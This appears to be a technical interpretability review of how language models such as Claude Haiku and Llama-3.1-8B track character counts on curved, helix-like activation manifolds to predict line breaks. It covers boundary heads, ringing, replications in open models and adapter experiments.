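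Two interventions show that Haiku uses this subspace. Deleting it in one early layer greatly increases the model's loss when the next token is a newline, but has little effect otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. However, any code for the count in those six dimensions could produce both results, even if it didn't form a curve.

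### Turning one curve against another

The evidence for the curve's shape comes from the next step, in which "boundary heads" compare it with a second curve. Each newline token carries this second curve, which represents the width of the line that the token ended. The query comes from the current count, and the key comes from the earlier width. After the head applies its query and key weights, count $i$ lines up best with width $i+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small offset. If the offset is 8, a token at 42 characters attends strongly to a newline that ended a 50-character line. The same weights work for other widths, and a random head in the same layer doesn't align the curves this way.

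This resembles the look-back rotation proposed for GPT-2's positions, except that here researchers found the alignment in the weights. As with positions, this wouldn't work if the counts lay along a straight line, because the score wouldn't peak where the count and the width nearly match.

One boundary head isn't enough either, because its output can be almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Their summed outputs trace an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters left, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance. Deleting or changing this two-dimensional representation also affects newlines specifically.

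Late in the model, the representations of the number of characters left, $i$, and the length of the next token, $j$, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. The next token fits if $i-j\ge 0$, and in the combined space a single flat boundary separates the cases that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from averages and tested it on real text, where it ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

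The researchers also used this account to correctly predict a failure. Some of the counting heads treat the string "@@" as a starting point, because it marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt drew these heads away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

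### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinguishable. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but it would have to be very long to separate neighbouring counts, and rescaling counteracts that length, as it does for GPT-2's positions. A curve that winds through about six dimensions can separate neighbouring counts without any vector becoming very long.

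Their mathematical version starts from an ideal set of similarities. Suppose 150 points lie around a loop, each similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. To fit these points into five dimensions with the least error, one keeps the five strongest eigenvectors, which are a constant and the sine-cosine pairs with one and two cycles. If each point is similar to only a very few neighbours, the five have almost equal strength, and the similarity at distance $d$ is approximately

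$$\frac15\left[1+2\cos\frac{2\pi d}{150}+2\cos\frac{4\pi d}{150}\right].$$

The similarity is 1 at distance 0, zero at 30, about −0.25 at 45, zero again at 60, and 0.2 at 75. The rise at long distances is called ringing. Haiku's average vectors show the same pattern, with negative similarity at middle distances and positive similarity further out. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with ringing.

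The capacity explanation overlaps heavily with the prediction that any smooth sequence has higher harmonics. In both, similarity depends on distance, so the components are waves. The capacity explanation adds that the model discards waves above a cutoff frequency. Discarding them doesn't change the stronger components, so a plot of the first three looks the same either way, and its ripples are no evidence of limited capacity. The 95 percent figure is also weak evidence, since a plain random walk has about 91 percent of its variance in six components.

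Ringing is better evidence, because similarity that falls steadily around a loop doesn't rise again at long distances, even after subtracting the mean. The ringing in Haiku's average vectors therefore favours a cutoff over a steady decline. The probes also ring, but this is weaker evidence, because a classifier trained to separate neighbouring counts may exaggerate the fast waves. Over the first few layers, the probes' central peaks narrow and their rings grow. The capacity explanation predicts this if the model is fitting a sharper peak into the same few dimensions.

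The sizes of the components could also help distinguish a cutoff from a random walk. A cutoff would produce several components of similar size followed by a sudden drop, while a random walk would produce a gradual decline. However, averaging over many tokens would cause some drop at high frequencies even if the model had discarded nothing. If the model's estimate is typically off by five characters, averaging reduces a wave with period 50 by about 18 percent and a wave with period 20 by about 71 percent.

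The most direct test would be to train small transformers on the same wrapped text with residual streams of different widths. Wider models should keep more waves if capacity sets the cutoff, but about the same number if the waves come only from smoothness. Nobody appears to have tried this. Position tables would also be worth testing, because a cutoff that varied with model size could explain why the peaks in GPT-2's position similarities move.

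The boundary heads suggest another reason for waves. A head can slide a curve made of sine-cosine pairs along itself by a fixed offset, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that it can't do this with a generic, strongly bent curve, including the kind in their simulation. Training may therefore favour waves because attention can rotate them. Haiku's curve fits this idea, since Fourier waves explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components. But smoothness also predicts waves, so the close fit doesn't show why they are there.

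The smoothness could come from the text, as it does for the years that Karkada and colleagues studied, but only indirectly, because Haiku has to compute the count from token lengths.

### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting newlines, the layer where a linear probe reads the count best, and the share of variance in the top three components at that layer.

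| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Top three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve, but it differs from Haiku's. The count is easiest to read in later layers, and the readings are less accurate than in Haiku, where the $R^2$ was 0.985 after layer 1. The first three components account for nearly all the variance, and components 4 to 6 usually look less orderly. In Llama, components 4 to 6 add only 0.9 percent of the variance, compared with about 8 percent in a random walk.

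Some of the differences may arise because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, while T-Tech used only one, 150 characters. At a fixed width, the number of characters left is always the width minus the count, so a probe trained to read one could be reading the other. A model might well compute the count first and the number of characters left in a later layer.

A character count that a probe can read also isn't enough for good line breaking. The two Pythia models have similar probe scores, but the larger one predicts newlines far more accurately. Overall model size doesn't explain the results either, since the largest GPT-2 does much worse than Pythia-410M. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more.

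T-Tech also measured the angle of each count in the plane of the first two components and fitted a steady rotation. The period was 154.7 characters for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen and 155.1 for Gemma, close to the line width. This is very weak evidence of a real period, because the same fit finds one even where none exists. Applied to the predicted components of a random walk over 150 counts, it gives a period of about 184, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Applied to those of the exponential decay used earlier for years, it gives about 156 when similarity fades quickly ($\sigma=0.1$).

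Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters in Llama-3.1-8B. A helix with period 155 should begin a second turn in that range, but the curve did not do so in the three dimensions they had fitted to shorter lines. The ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent for counts from 20 to 300. These results show no sign of a repeating wave, though the model may simply count poorly on such long lines.

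The comparison of two curves has replicated better than the exact shape of either one. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. They found three "countdown heads" in layer 18 whose outputs peak at different distances from the end. The heads also work when the model must infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the researchers replaced the activations at the end of each with those from a prompt with shorter strings. Llama then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length.

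In these heads, the keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lie on similar curves. For two of the three heads, a query matches best with the key for its own position, while the third is somewhat skewed. The similarities show ringing, as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues also found heads active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The patching shows that the stored length matters, but the match between the curves is only an observation, because no one has changed a curve's shape to test the effect.

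The pattern doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth, one component explained over 90 percent of the variance, but in the smaller Gemma model it mostly separated depth 0 from the rest, and depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. Number size needed four or five components and showed no clear order. In Qwen, some heads strongly transformed the indentation curve but kept its order, which is the closest match to the behaviour in Haiku. Bassi and Tomar altered each quantity's subspace and tested whether a probe could still read the quantity, so their results don't show whether the models use these curves.

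In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The curve formed at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve approached its final shape. These results closely link the subspace to the task, but a straight line that formed at the same time could produce the same results.

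### Training Llama towards an ideal helix

Todd and colleagues tested the shape more directly, with the approach from their months experiment. Llama-3.1-8B's line breaks miss the target width by 13.5 characters on average, largely because it sometimes breaks a line 40 to 100 characters too early. They trained small adapters in layers 0 to 5 on lines of up to 150 characters and tested them on widths up to 300. One adapter was trained on the correct next tokens. The other was trained only to move the average layer 5 vector for each count towards an ideal helix that turns once every 155 characters and rises steadily.

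The helix adapter cut the error to 7.3 characters without training on the model's predictions. The adapter trained on the correct tokens had an error of 4.6 characters. With five or more earlier lines to learn from, their errors differed by only about 0.4 characters.

Todd and colleagues then copied the cleaned-up helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one. The error fell only to 12.9, whichever adapter the coordinates came from, so a cleaner helix in these three dimensions isn't sufficient for most of the improvement. It isn't necessary either, because training on the correct tokens gave the lowest error with little change to the helix. The ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variance in the original model, 73 percent after training on the correct tokens, and 93 percent after helix training.

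Other training targets show how much the helix itself contributed:

| Training target | Mean error, characters |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix, in the probes' directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle without the linear rise | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged, in the helix's directions | 9.0 |
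| The model's own averages, enlarged, in the top three components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix, in random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the top three components | 13.2 |

Training a single probe to read the correct count gives about 90 percent of the helix's improvement. A helix in random directions gives almost half of it, perhaps because it also makes the adapter compute a better count. The helical shape seems to help a little, but most of the benefit comes from representing the count more accurately.

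Deleting different directions leads to different conclusions about whether Llama needs its existing curve. Deleting the top three principal components in layer 5 raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect, so Llama needs something in those three components. Deleting the three probe directions that define the ideal helix had little effect on lines within the training range but did more damage on wider ones.

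This makes the failed patch harder to interpret. If Llama hardly relies on the probe directions, inserting a cleaner helix there should do little, even if the model computes with a curve in other directions. The last row of the table shows that training towards an ideal helix barely helped in the three components that Llama demonstrably needs, so the useful curve there probably has a different shape.

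The missing improvement was also spread across many directions. In layer 5, copying the 64 directions in which the trained and original models differed most had no effect, while copying 1,024 of the 4,096 recovered 68 percent of the gain. In layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions recovered about as much. Helix training evidently changed much more than the helix, and it slightly lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent. Training on the correct tokens left the score almost unchanged.

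A better test of sufficiency in Llama would be to repeat the intervention used on Haiku, replacing the average vector for one character count with the average for another in the top three components. If those components set the count that later layers use, increasing that count by ten should make Llama break the line about ten characters earlier.
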